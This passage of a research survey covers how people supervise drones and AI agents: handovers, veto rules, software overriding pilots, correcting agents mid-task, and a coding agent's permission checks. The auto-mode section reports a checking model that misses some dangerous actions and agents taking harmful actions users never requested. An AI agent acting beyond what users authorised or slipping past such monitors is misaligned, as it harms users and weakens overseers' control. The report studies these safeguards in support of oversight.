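The method keeps the calculation manageable by assuming that the software will have identified the true aim after the next movement. The software therefore never makes a movement just to gather information. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage because frequent questions would frustrate people. The advantage is smaller when the two roofs are far apart and a wrong turn would use up the battery, because a short question might then be worth the interruption.

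Ten people with experience in robotics compared the new method with blending. They used two joysticks to move a robot arm and pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. They finished faster and used less input with the new method, but tended to prefer blending. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), though the preference was not statistically significant. One participant complained that the arm seemed to have a mind of its own.

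The blending system in this study used the distance rule, so it gave no help at the start of each movement. A better measure of confidence might have narrowed the gap in speed. The recordings also help to explain the preferences. Some people who liked the new method let the arm move mostly on its own and only nudged it towards the right object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm. The new method assumes that people give the same input whether or not the robot is helping, but both groups changed their input when it helped.

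### Switching

Switching avoids the mast problem because only one command reaches the motors. The difficulty is then deciding who can start a handover. If only the operator can, she has to notice when one is needed. If only the software can, she can't take back control of the drone when the software is wrong but its confidence is high. If both can, the design also needs a rule for what happens when she takes control and the software immediately tries to take it back.

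When control of a drone passes to the operator, she has to know which drone it is, where it is heading and why the software is handing it over. She also has to know what the software has been compensating for, which the pilot of the Boeing 747 with the failing engine did not know. When she returns control, the software needs input on why she took over, or it will go back to what it was doing.

Late handovers fail because too little of the intervention window remains when the person begins. Suppose a drone's camera mists over and the software hands the operator the controls 40 metres from a church tower. She has 8 seconds, the same as she had for the power line. An alarm alerts her within a second, but she has been watching another drone and needs 6 seconds to understand this one. With the other steps unchanged, the total is 12.5 seconds, so the drone hits the tower. If the software stops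 steering at the moment of handover, nobody is flying the drone for most of that time.

A handover at 100 metres would have given the operator 20 seconds. But software that hands over this early will also do so in many cases that would have resolved themselves, and every needless handover adds to the queue. It is often better for the software to brake and keep control until she confirms that she has taken over. If the drone is hovering by then, she has as long as its battery lasts.

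### When people choose to switch

In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) write that most existing designs either fix the division of control or let the system adjust it. They studied when people choose to change it themselves, using a form of chess in which two partners play one side. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides where to move it. Before every turn, the person chose which role to take, and a chess program took the other.

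Eight members of a chess club each played a full game. Their ratings ranged from 400 (beginner) to 2200 (strong club player). The program played at a rating of 1500 and had learned from human games, so it made human-like mistakes. Nargund and colleagues excluded opening moves and positions that were already won or lost, which left 381 choices of role. The players changed role in 133 of them.

Before a switch, players' eyes moved around the board more, and their gaze was less predictable. They also switched more often in fragile positions, where more depended on the next move. In interviews, players said they often let the program pick the piece when they had many options or were unsure what to do. They picked it themselves when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or had lost faith in the program. Only three of the eight behaved as they had said they would before the game, so a fixed setting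 that an operator chooses at the start of a shift may not match what she wants later.

Moves after a switch were slightly worse, by about a tenth of a pawn on average. But people switched in harder positions, so the switching may not have caused the worse play. Nargund and colleagues suggest that having to choose a role every turn was itself tiring.

They then trained a model to predict switches, once per second, from the player's gaze, facial expression and thinking time. Its F1 score was 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed switches and false alarms. The model was right 60.5 per cent of the time. Adding information about the chess position raised accuracy to 64.7 per cent but lowered the F1 score to 0.63.

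This is a weak result for a system that might act on the prediction. In the data used for the model, players kept the same role in about 65 per cent of choices, so always predicting "no switch" would be right about as often as the model. The comparison is rough, because the model's score counts each second of a long turn separately. The test also used later or earlier parts of the same people's games, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do with a new player. At best, the software could use such a prediction as a cue to offer the operator control. The prediction is far too unreliable to justify giving her control of a moving drone without her asking.

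The players started every handover, and the chess position did not change while they thought. The study therefore gives no evidence about handovers that the system starts or that happen while the situation is changing.

### Vetoes and short deadlines

Two levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale let the operator block an action. At one, the system waits until the operator approves the action (the approval rule), and at the other it acts unless the operator stops it (the veto rule). With plenty of time, the two rules give the same result because the operator answers every proposal.

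They differ when the operator can't answer in time. Suppose the drones propose 100 times to leave their search patterns and follow a warm shape drifting in the water. Ninety of the shapes are people and ten are animals or debris. The operator is always correct when she answers before the shape drifts out of view. The shares of proposals she answers in time are invented for this example.

| Time to answer | Proposals she answers | "Wait until approved": people not followed | "Act unless stopped": wrong shapes followed |
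|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 s | 80% | 18 | 2 |
| 5 s | 10% | 81 | 9 |

As the deadline shortens, a system that needs a person's approval ends up hardly ever acting, so it misses actions it should have taken. A system that acts unless a person vetoes it ends up acting almost entirely by itself, and it takes wrong actions as a result.

A shorter deadline makes both rules worse, but on these assumptions it doesn't change which one is better. For each unanswered proposal, the expected harm is 0.9 times the harm of missing a person under the first rule, and 0.1 times the harm of following a wrong shape under the second. Waiting for approval is better only if a wrong action does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one. That isn't true here, because following a log wastes a few minutes, while a swimmer lost from sight may die. It could easily be true of a descent into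 the helicopter's path, which should require the operator's approval.

Silence should not count as a considered answer under either rule. An operator who is on the phone has not consented, and one who has only been monitoring all morning may have lost track of the scene. Under the approval rule, a rushed operator may also approve every request, which is a central worry about approval in military targeting.

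The software can also hold a veto over the person. In a method engineers call minimum intervention, the software checks whether the person's command would lead to an unsafe state, and replaces the command if so. For example, a drone brakes if its operator steers it at a power line, but otherwise follows her commands. This method typically fails when the software blocks a good command because its information about the surroundings is wrong. Its map might still show a wall that the flood has knocked down, and the software would then block the operator from flying the drone through the gap to someone on the other side.

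### Whether the system should override the operator

The case for going further and letting software take the controls is strongest in aviation. Pilots who lose sight of the horizon can become spatially disorientated and misjudge which way up they are or how they are moving. They may then push the stick the wrong way while sure they are correcting the aircraft. Mannan (2026), in *Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks*, cites a Federal Aviation Administration report that attributes 367 fatal accidents in American general aviation between 2003 and 2021 to disorientation. Software with working instruments doesn't have these illusions and can react faster. Mannan argues that it makes sense for the software to take over if the pilot is ignoring its guidance and about to crash, until the danger has passed.

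The objection is that this removes the person's control when it matters most. The software is also more likely to be wrong in an emergency, because that is when sensors fail and conditions stop resembling the training data. It may be unable to tell from the stick movements alone whether a pilot is disorientated or has seen something the software hasn't detected. Following the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, Mannan accepts part of this objection and says that people should still be able to override the software.

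A disorientated pilot will probably cancel the software's takeover if pushing the stick is enough to do so. But if the pilot can't cancel it, nobody can correct the software's mistakes.

Experiments with disorientated people support parts of both arguments. In *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (Mannan, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), 20 people tried to balance a simulated pendulum with a joystick. The pendulum was a disc of dots on a screen, and half the dots jumped at random. With this display, people can tell how fast they are moving but not how far they have tipped, according to *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing* (Mannan and Krishnaswamy, 2024). A tilt of more than 60 degrees counted as a crash. When a crash seemed likely, an assistant displayed an arrow showing which way to push.

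Before involving people, Mannan and colleagues tested the assistants on six simulated pilots that accepted 80 per cent of the advice, which is closer to a takeover by the system. The simulated pilots crashed 123 times without help, 37 times with the best assistant, and 125 times with another that was trained on recordings of people who balanced well. Both assistants were among the five used in the later human study. Following the software's advice can therefore prevent most crashes or none, depending on the software.

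The 20 people followed the suggestions less often. They moved the stick in the suggested direction within 450 milliseconds about 44 per cent of the time, and some of those movements must have been ones they would have made anyway. In the first session, the three assistants that had learned by trial and error in the simulation tended to reduce crashes more than the two that imitated people. But in the second session, one of the twelve people using the trial-and-error assistants reported high trust, compared with four of the eight using the assistants that imitated people. After Mannan and colleagues retrained the assistants on people's corrections, 70 per cent of participants preferred the new version, although they followed its advice slightly less often.

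With four people per assistant, these differences are only suggestive. They give some support to letting the system override the person, since people may ignore good advice because it feels wrong. They also suggest that people would fight an override, which could leave the aircraft in a worse state than if either the person or the system had sole control.

In Mannan's later study, 26 people flew a simulated plane through a series of markers in two sessions about a week apart. In the first session they flew three ways: without help, with an arrow that pointed to the next marker, and with a "ghost plane" that showed how the software would fly. In the second they flew without help, with a retrained ghost plane, and with a version of it that appeared only when a crash seemed likely or when they hadn't seen the next marker for 30 seconds.

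None of these aids significantly changed the number of crashes. The arrow helped people collect more markers. The first ghost plane reduced the highest forces on the aircraft, but people using it spent more time upside down and made more extreme stick movements. Twelve people of intermediate skill gained the most. The four experts often did worse with the ghost plane, though four people are too few for a firm conclusion.

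Trust again depended on more than results. On a seven-point scale, people rated their trust in the arrow at 5.5 and in the first ghost plane at 3.7. The retrained ghost plane scored 3.4 when always visible and 4.0 when it appeared only as needed. About 84 per cent preferred it to appear only as needed, even though this made no significant difference to crashes or markers.

In both studies the software only gave advice and never took the controls from a person. The results show that advice may not be enough, but they can't show that a takeover would work better. The software's own errors are another reason for caution. The agent behind the first ghost plane crashed in two of nine test flights when it flew alone. The crash predictor in the balance study gave so many false alarms that Mannan and colleagues let it trigger advice only at a predicted risk of 80 per cent. A false alarm that puts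 an arrow on the screen only draws a glance, but one that takes the stick away from a competent pilot could cause a crash.

A fair test would let the software take over in some trials, and would include trials in which the software, not the person, is wrong. Until someone runs such a test, the case for letting software override a person is strongest where the hazard is easy to detect, there is too little time for any person to respond, and the software can put the machine into a safe state. Braking a drone in front of a wire meets all three conditions. Flying an aeroplane out of a spin doesn't meet the third, because an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air.

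The operator in the school won't lose her sense of balance, but she can make a similar mistake by steering the fourth drone while looking at the picture from the second. If the fourth drone then brakes in front of a wire, it should show her why it braked, hover and give the controls straight back. To fly on, she should have to hold down a separate button as well as push the stick. She is unlikely to do that by accident if she is steering the wrong drone, but it takes only a second if she can see that the "wire" is a strand of bunting.

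## Redirecting language-model agents in the middle of a task

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task one action at a time. The model reads its context, which is the text of the task so far, and chooses an action, such as opening a web page or sending an email. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, which the model rereads before choosing its next action. Writers on these agents usually call the operator the user.

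A message from the user becomes part of the text the agent reads. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a design in which the software queues the message, checks the queue after each event and handles the message before the agent goes on. The message doesn't stop an action already under way. If an agent acts every ten seconds and the user needs a minute to notice a problem and type a correction, the agent will take about six more actions before the correction arrives.

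Zhai and colleagues distinguish what the agent has read and reasoned from what it has done to the outside world. Its reading and reasoning are only text, so the software can always cut them back to an earlier point, but its actions in the outside world may be impossible to reverse.

Suppose the operator in the school has told an agent on her laptop to move the care home's residents to the sports centre. The agent has taken six actions when she writes, "The sports centre is flooding. Use the church hall."

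| Action already taken | Can the agent undo it? | What the agent should do now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looked up which shelters are open | It changed nothing | Look again, because the list may be out of date |
| 2. Saved a list of residents | Yes, by deleting the file | Keep it |
| 3. Reserved beds at the sports centre | Yes, by cancelling for free | Cancel |
| 4. Texted the sports centre's address to families | No, but a second text can correct it | Send the correction |
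| 5. Paid for meals at the sports centre, with no refund | No | Tell her the money is gone, and order more |
| 6. Asked the pharmacy to pack medicines | No, but a phone call can cancel it | Keep it |

Zhai and colleagues call these four kinds of action idempotent (the first row), reversible, compensable (the texts and the pharmacy request) and irreversible (the payment). They conclude that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility", since even a much better model can't unsend a text. This conclusion follows almost directly from their definitions, but it is useful to designers, who can make agents easier to correct by giving them actions they can undo and postponing the others. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a programming agent that runs each task on its own branch, a line of changes kept separate from the user's main copy of the code.

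### Stopping, pausing and adding guidance

A user can redirect an agent by stopping it and starting again, by waiting for it to pause, or by sending guidance while it works.

Stopping is the safest choice if the next action could do harm, but restarting repeats work that was still good and doesn't correct the texts the families have already received. A pause before each batch of texts would let the operator check the address, but she would have to be there to answer, and she might learn about the flooding between pauses. Guidance sent during the work avoids the drawbacks of both, but the agent may acknowledge it and then continue from its old assumptions.

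Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *STEERSEARCH* that recent versions of ChatGPT let users refine a request while a long answer is in progress. Zhai and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that current agents force users either to wait for a possibly wrong result or to interrupt and lose everything.

Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for how far back an agent should go after such a message. The software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. It cuts the context back to just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything from that point on where possible, and lets the agent plan again. In the care home example, the first such action is the text to the families, so the agent keeps actions 1 to 3.

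The rule was tested on simulated event planning, travel booking and report publishing, in tasks of 12 to 15 steps. The results were statistically indistinguishable in quality from those of a full restart, and the agent wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The messages were scripted to contradict a particular earlier action, so the test provides little evidence about how the rule would handle the vague messages a hurried person might send.

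The rule also makes two mistakes in the care home example. It cancels the pharmacy request, which was still correct, because the request came after the texts. It also leaves the beds at the sports centre reserved, because it doesn't check for conflicts among reversible actions. The agent might notice the reservation when it plans again, but the rule doesn't ensure this. Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule has the lowest cost, but the proof assumes that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict, and it covers only rollbacks to a single point in time.

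### A test of interrupted web agents

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents respond to a change of instructions. It used 165 tasks on test websites, including a forum, a shop, a map and a site for sharing code. A language model rewrote each task as an initial request and a later message, and the researchers checked the results. The later message supplies a missing detail (an addition), corrects a mistake (a revision) or removes a requirement (a retraction).

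The researchers first ran each agent on the initial request alone. They then replayed the first 60 per cent of that run, inserted the message and let the agent continue. They judged both runs by what the user finally wanted. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with the message and, in brackets, without it, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
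|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

The message helped every model with every type of change. It helped least with retractions, presumably because an agent that obeys an unnecessary restriction can still reach the right answer.

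Even the best model failed almost half the tasks after receiving the message. But the study has no runs in which the agent had the full instruction from the start, so it can't show how many of these failures the interruption caused. Some tasks may have been too hard even without the interruption. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

Agents that recovered usually did so quickly, and success rates levelled off about ten actions after the message. After additions, the average number of actions hardly changed, but the models wrote more text, from 3 per cent for Mistral to 44 per cent for Haiku. In the Claude models, most of the extra text came from tasks that failed with or without the message. An agent that writes more after a correction may therefore not be recovering.

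In another test, the researchers spread the missing information over three messages. Opus completed 5 per cent of tasks with no messages, 21 per cent with one, 36 per cent with two and 42 per cent with three. DeepSeek did slightly worse with three than with two. Zou and colleagues interpret this as later messages interfering with earlier ones, but the difference was a single task.

When agents fail, they typically accept the user's new message without correcting what they have already set up. In one task, the user asked how long it would take to walk and to drive to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the journey should start at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map site's "From" box and reported times from there. In a successful run, it changed the starting point and had the site recalculate the route before answering. The care home agent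 would make the same mistake if it texted the church hall's address to the families but left the beds reserved at the sports centre.

### Answering the old question

An agent can also keep pursuing an old goal when it has made no external changes that need correcting. Thakur and colleagues found that search agents sometimes look up the evidence for a new question and then answer the previous one. They call this answer-target anchoring. In their example, an agent has found that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters when the user asks how many countries the team has played in. The agent has to remember the team but stop trying to identify it.

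To measure this, they broke complex questions into smaller ones and inserted them one at a time while the agent was searching. They compared agents trained only on fixed questions with agents whose training included interruptions. During that training, follow-up questions arrived at random times, and the software deleted any answer given too early but kept the evidence the agent had found. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions.

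| Model | Training | Whole question at the start | Smaller questions during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Fixed questions | 33.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With interruptions | 36.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed questions | 41.5 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | With interruptions | 42.3 | 44.6 |

Unlike the web study, this comparison includes a score for the same problems without interruption. The older model lost two thirds of its accuracy when the questions arrived during the search, and training recovered most of the loss. Adding a reward for reasoning that moved towards the new question raised its score further, to 39.6 per cent. The newer model lost much less to begin with, so part of the problem may disappear as models improve.

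The follow-up questions all led towards the original answer, and breaking up a hard question may have made it easier. When a user changes her mind, by contrast, the agent has to discard some of what it was doing. The result is therefore good evidence that training can help an agent follow a question that changes through follow-ups, but weaker evidence that it can help when the user abandons a goal.

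### Supervision by another model

In these experiments, the researchers chose when to supply the correction. In practice, somebody has to notice that one is needed. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared correcting an agent during its work with planning the work beforehand and checking it afterwards. The supervisor was a language model, not a person.

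The agent answered questions by searching Wikipedia, and it tended to get stuck on part of the problem. In one example, its first search found the actress it needed, but it then made three more searches about the same film. After each step, the supervising model quickly judged whether intervening was likely to change the outcome. If so, it reasoned at more length and wrote guidance.

Without supervision, the agent had an F1 score of 42.7 out of 100. F1 here measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer. The table shows how much each of the three kinds of supervision changed the agent's score. Shen and colleagues used the same supervising model for all three. The changes for planning and checking are calculated from their results on seven sets of questions.

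| Supervision | Before training the supervisor | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Planning beforehand | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| Checking afterwards | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| Steering during the work | +1.8 | +6.7 |

The trained supervisor intervened a little less than once per task on average. Without further training, it also helped agents built on three other models. Searching Wikipedia does no damage, so the only harm from a late correction in this experiment was lost time. Intervening during the task might have a larger advantage over checking afterwards when the agent sends texts or spends money.

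However, badly chosen interventions made results worse. In a team of five agents with different roles, an untrained supervisor that intervened whenever one agent handed work to another lowered the score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns from 9 to 24. After training, the supervisor raised the score by 5.3 points when it intervened at every handover.

These results don't transfer directly to people. The supervising model read every step and had no other tasks. It was also more capable than the agent it supervised, so some of the improvement may have come from that rather than from the timing of its guidance. A person might benefit more from the quick judgement alone, if the software used it to point out which agent to look at.

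### Keeping a correction local

An agent can avoid mistakes like cancelling the pharmacy request by recording which pieces of work depend on which instructions. *CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this for doctors selecting patients for a study. The agent keeps a persistent specification, a structured list of the requirements and how they combine. When the doctor sends a correction, the agent changes only the affected part of the list.

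Suppose the doctor asks for patients with type 2 diabetes or hypertension, then adds that they must be under 40. The agent adds an age requirement and reuses the two searches it has done. If she later changes the age limit, it repeats the age search and combines the results again. It reuses a result only if the requirement behind it and everything that requirement depends on are unchanged, regardless of the order of the work.

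Chen and colleagues compared local correction with rewriting the whole specification after each correction, using 126 corrections based on real clinical-trial criteria. Accuracy on individual requirements was about the same, at 77.0 per cent for local correction and 76.4 per cent for rewriting. Local correction reduced the average delay from 48.6 to 17.1 seconds when the first specification was complete, and from 69.7 to 38.8 seconds when the agent was still working on it.

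The drawback is that an agent that edits one requirement can break its logical connection to the others. For example, if it attached the age limit only to hypertension, it would include diabetics of any age. Local correction got the logical structure right in 86 per cent of the cases that Chen and colleagues could compare, against 94 per cent for starting again, though with only 35 cases the difference wasn't significant. The handling of ambiguous corrections is more worrying, because saving time doesn't help if the agent makes the wrong change. Agents using local correction asked for clarification in only one of eight ambiguous cases, compared with four of eight for starting again.

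Other designs show users a plan or a record of steps that they can edit. Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI lets users change the agent's plan and interrupt its work. Chen and colleagues also describe Plover, which lets users revise a plan without losing earlier progress, and MUSE, which turns a data-analysis agent's detailed log into steps that users can point to and change. These designs make it easier for users to say what is wrong, since "change step 4" is less ambiguous than "not that address".

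It is still unclear how well people can use a persistent specification under pressure. Chen and colleagues wrote the corrections themselves rather than collecting them from doctors at work, and they list a study with clinicians as future work.

### How people supervise a coding agent

A February 2026 study by Anthropic examined how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent, in everyday use. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an unofficial summary of the study, reports that this rises to more than 40 per cent with experience, while interruptions rise from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

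These two trends are compatible. A user who approves every action can reject a bad one when the agent asks, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she stops approving actions, interrupting is her main way to correct the agent while it works. Experienced users seem to move from approving each action (human in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (human on the loop).

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that Claude Code pauses to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. This suggests that much of the human input responds to the agent's own questions, so the weaknesses of such questions matter here too.

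The data can't show how well people supervise. An interruption is counted the same way whether it prevents a serious mistake or spoils good work, and the data don't show what users missed. Experienced users may also choose different tasks from beginners, and people unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it before becoming experienced. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which appears to reprint Anthropic's text, adds that approving each action is the default setting, so part of the trend may be users changing the settings to suit themselves.

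### Approval fatigue and auto mode

People who must approve many actions gradually stop paying attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. It reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent.

Most of the actions were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because people often reject a plan to ask for something different. Still, they suggest that people engage more when asked what the agent should do than when asked about a long series of individual commands.

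Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which software makes most of these decisions:

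1. The software allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. A separate language model makes a quick decision about most other actions. Its instructions tell it to block an action if in doubt.
3. If it blocks the action, it considers the case again with written reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it escalates to the user.

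The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous action is harmless. Anthropic published these error rates:

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Real actions beyond what the user wanted, missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

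The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but increases the share of dangerous actions that get through. The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, all of which somebody had noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history.

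When Anthropic gave auto mode the dangerous commands from the tester experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The experiment is strong evidence that routine approval is a poor safeguard, but it probably exaggerates how badly people do. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. The decline over a session may also be partly because people who approve quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic, which is evaluating its own product, also reports that among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with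 auto mode. Users chose their mode, so differences between their tasks could explain some of that gap.

Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it, but it can't check whether the user still wants it. The operator told the agent to send the residents to the sports centre, and only she knows that the building is flooding. A checker with access only to her instructions would have good reason to allow a text giving that address. Automatic checks can spare her dozens of approvals, but she still needs a way to send the agent a correction.

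### One person and many agents

In the experiments above, each supervisor or source of corrections followed one task at a time. Someone running many agents must divide their attention among them, and there is little direct evidence on how well live steering works under those conditions.

As with drones, her fan-out falls if she has to work out what each agent has been doing before she can help it. Reading back through an agent's work could easily take longer than writing the correction.

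She also can't watch for mistakes as she might with one agent, because ten agents that each act every ten seconds take 60 actions a minute. Her job is then mostly to set goals, review plans, answer questions and stop an agent when something has clearly gone wrong. She can still initiate corrections herself, but they will usually come from outside news, such as a phone call about the sports centre, rather than from reading the agents' work.

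Such a correction may affect several agents at once. Claude Code's agents can delegate work to other agents, which Anthropic notes treat the delegating agent's instructions as if they came from the user. If the operator corrects only the delegating agent, the others may continue with the old instructions unless the software passes the correction on.

A shared specification would let her make the correction once. She changes "sports centre" to "church hall", and the agents responsible for transport, beds and meals check the new entry before their next action. Designers could also have the agents put off texts and payments until the end of each task, which would leave more time for the correction to arrive. In a flood, though, families who get the address late may already have set off for somewhere else.

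## Interfaces for directing fast systems

An operator can correct a drone or a software agent only if her interface shows her the problem and lets her enter a correction. The interface is everything she sees, hears and touches while directing the system, such as a map, an alarm or a control stick. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) names three requirements for people and robots that work together. Observability means the operator can see the relevant parts of what the system is doing and what it knows. Predictability means she can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means she can change what it does with an order, a suggestion or a timely warning.

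A display can easily seem to meet one of these requirements without doing so, as these invented examples from the flood show.

| Requirement | A design that meets it | A design that only seems to |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Each drone's label gives its task and the reason: "Mill Street, heat on roof, image 4 min old" | Six live video windows, which show what each camera sees but not what the drone is looking for |
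| Predictability | A line on the map shows the next minute of flight and moves when the plan changes | A line to the drone's final destination, which leaves out the descents on the way |
| Directability | She deletes the Mill Street roof and all six drones replan | A "skip" button turns one drone away but leaves the roof on the shared list |

Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability for the person and the robot to help each other as needed. They advise against maximising any of the three, because too much information can be as much of a problem as too little. To work out what is enough, the designer lists the steps of the task, who can do each one and who could assist.

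In 2001, Terrence Fong described a robot that could steer around obstacles but couldn't always determine whether it could drive through one. A person could help if she saw the obstacle, knew that the robot would ask before going on, and gave an answer that changed its route. Fong's handheld display showed her a picture and a yes-or-no question, and the robot decided for itself if she took too long. A yes or no was enough because it covered everything she had to contribute, but it wouldn't be enough for an operator who needs to tell the system that a family has left a roof.

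### A script the operator could change

Johnson and colleagues used their method in a robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, with a delay of at least half a second. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

The team first recorded a successful attempt at grasping and lifting the hose, then had the robot replay it as a script. The robot couldn't check its grip, and the script didn't let the operator check it. After many failures, the team let the operator play the script one step at a time, with a picture of the next action. She could now spot a mistake before it happened, but she could only abort and write a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change a step, repeat it or skip it.

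In the competition, the operator used 50 scripts over five hose runs, and half of them ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused nine times to check progress and corrected seven scripted actions. Eight scripts still failed, and the operator recovered from all eight failures.

The operator could also correct the robot's model of its surroundings. The robot couldn't recognise the hose, so the operator placed a virtual hose over the real one on the screen. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one, and the operator saw the error and corrected it by dragging the virtual hose back. This happened 34 times during the hose runs.

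The team came first out of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is only weak evidence for the interface, because the teams differed in many other ways, and Johnson and colleagues say they also put a lot of effort into making the robot walk reliably. The counts of pauses and corrections are more informative, because they show an operator using the controls that the first version of the script lacked.

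### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman's Playbook approach borrows from team sports, in which a coach calls a named play and the players already know most of what it involves. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* argues that this kind of delegation needs a shared task model, which breaks every task into smaller ones that both the operator and the software recognise. The operator can then give orders at any level of detail.

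Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft:

1. The operator chooses one of three plays, such as "airfield denial". The software knows that this play involves flying in, attacking and flying out.
2. She clicks on a map to supply the four places the play requires, which are a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous.
3. If she wants to, she opens any part of the play and settles the details, such as whether the aircraft fly in formation. The menus offer only the options that are feasible at the time.
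4. She presses "Finish Plan". Planning software fills in everything she has left open, or reports that it can't, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel on board.

She can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. Miller's full scheme has five ways to delegate. In the flood, they might look like this:

- A goal: "Find everyone on the south bank."
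- A plan: "Fly a street search, then return to base."
- Something to avoid: "Stay out of the helicopter corridor."
- Something to include: "Pass over the care home on the way."
- A policy, which ranks outcomes without fixing any of them: "Finding people matters more than saving battery."

The prototype accepted only plans and instructions about what to include. Miller had built it for planning before a mission, and operators could not yet define new plays. Using plays in flight is harder because the software has to recognise which parts of a play no longer apply, such as takeoff for a drone that is already in the air.

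Plays save time because someone has worked them out in advance. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes a similar approach in the US Navy's Aegis combat system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares packages of automatic behaviour that the captain can activate. But there is no play for a situation nobody foresaw, such as the family in the rowing boat that follows a drone. The operator then has to build a plan from smaller pieces or fly the drone by hand.

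The National Academies committee reviewed experiments in which plays reduced operators' workload, even in conditions the plays were not designed for. It also warned of the out-of-the-loop problem, since an operator who queues up many tasks may lose track of the situation and fail to notice when she needs to step in. The committee listed the effect of plays on operators' awareness as a gap in the research.

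With a Playbook, the person decides how much to delegate. Studies have generally found this better for workload, performance and user preference than letting the system decide, though the committee notes that there are few such studies. An operator may, however, be too busy to make the choice.

### Changing the priorities

A planner is software that decides which vehicle does which job and when. It compares possible schedules by scoring each one with a formula called an objective function. Designers usually fix this formula in advance, so the planner keeps using the original priorities after the operator's priorities have changed.

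In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change the planner's objective function during a simulated mission. Each operator supervised four vehicles that searched for and tracked targets. The planner proposed schedules, which the operator could accept, reject or modify. In one version of the interface, the operator chose a single variable for the planner to use. In another, the operator could choose any combination of variables, which the planner weighted equally.

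Suppose the flood planner scores two jobs on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores below are invented.

| | North bank | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Short flight | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Frail people | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Average of the first two | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Average of all three | 0.63 | 0.67 |

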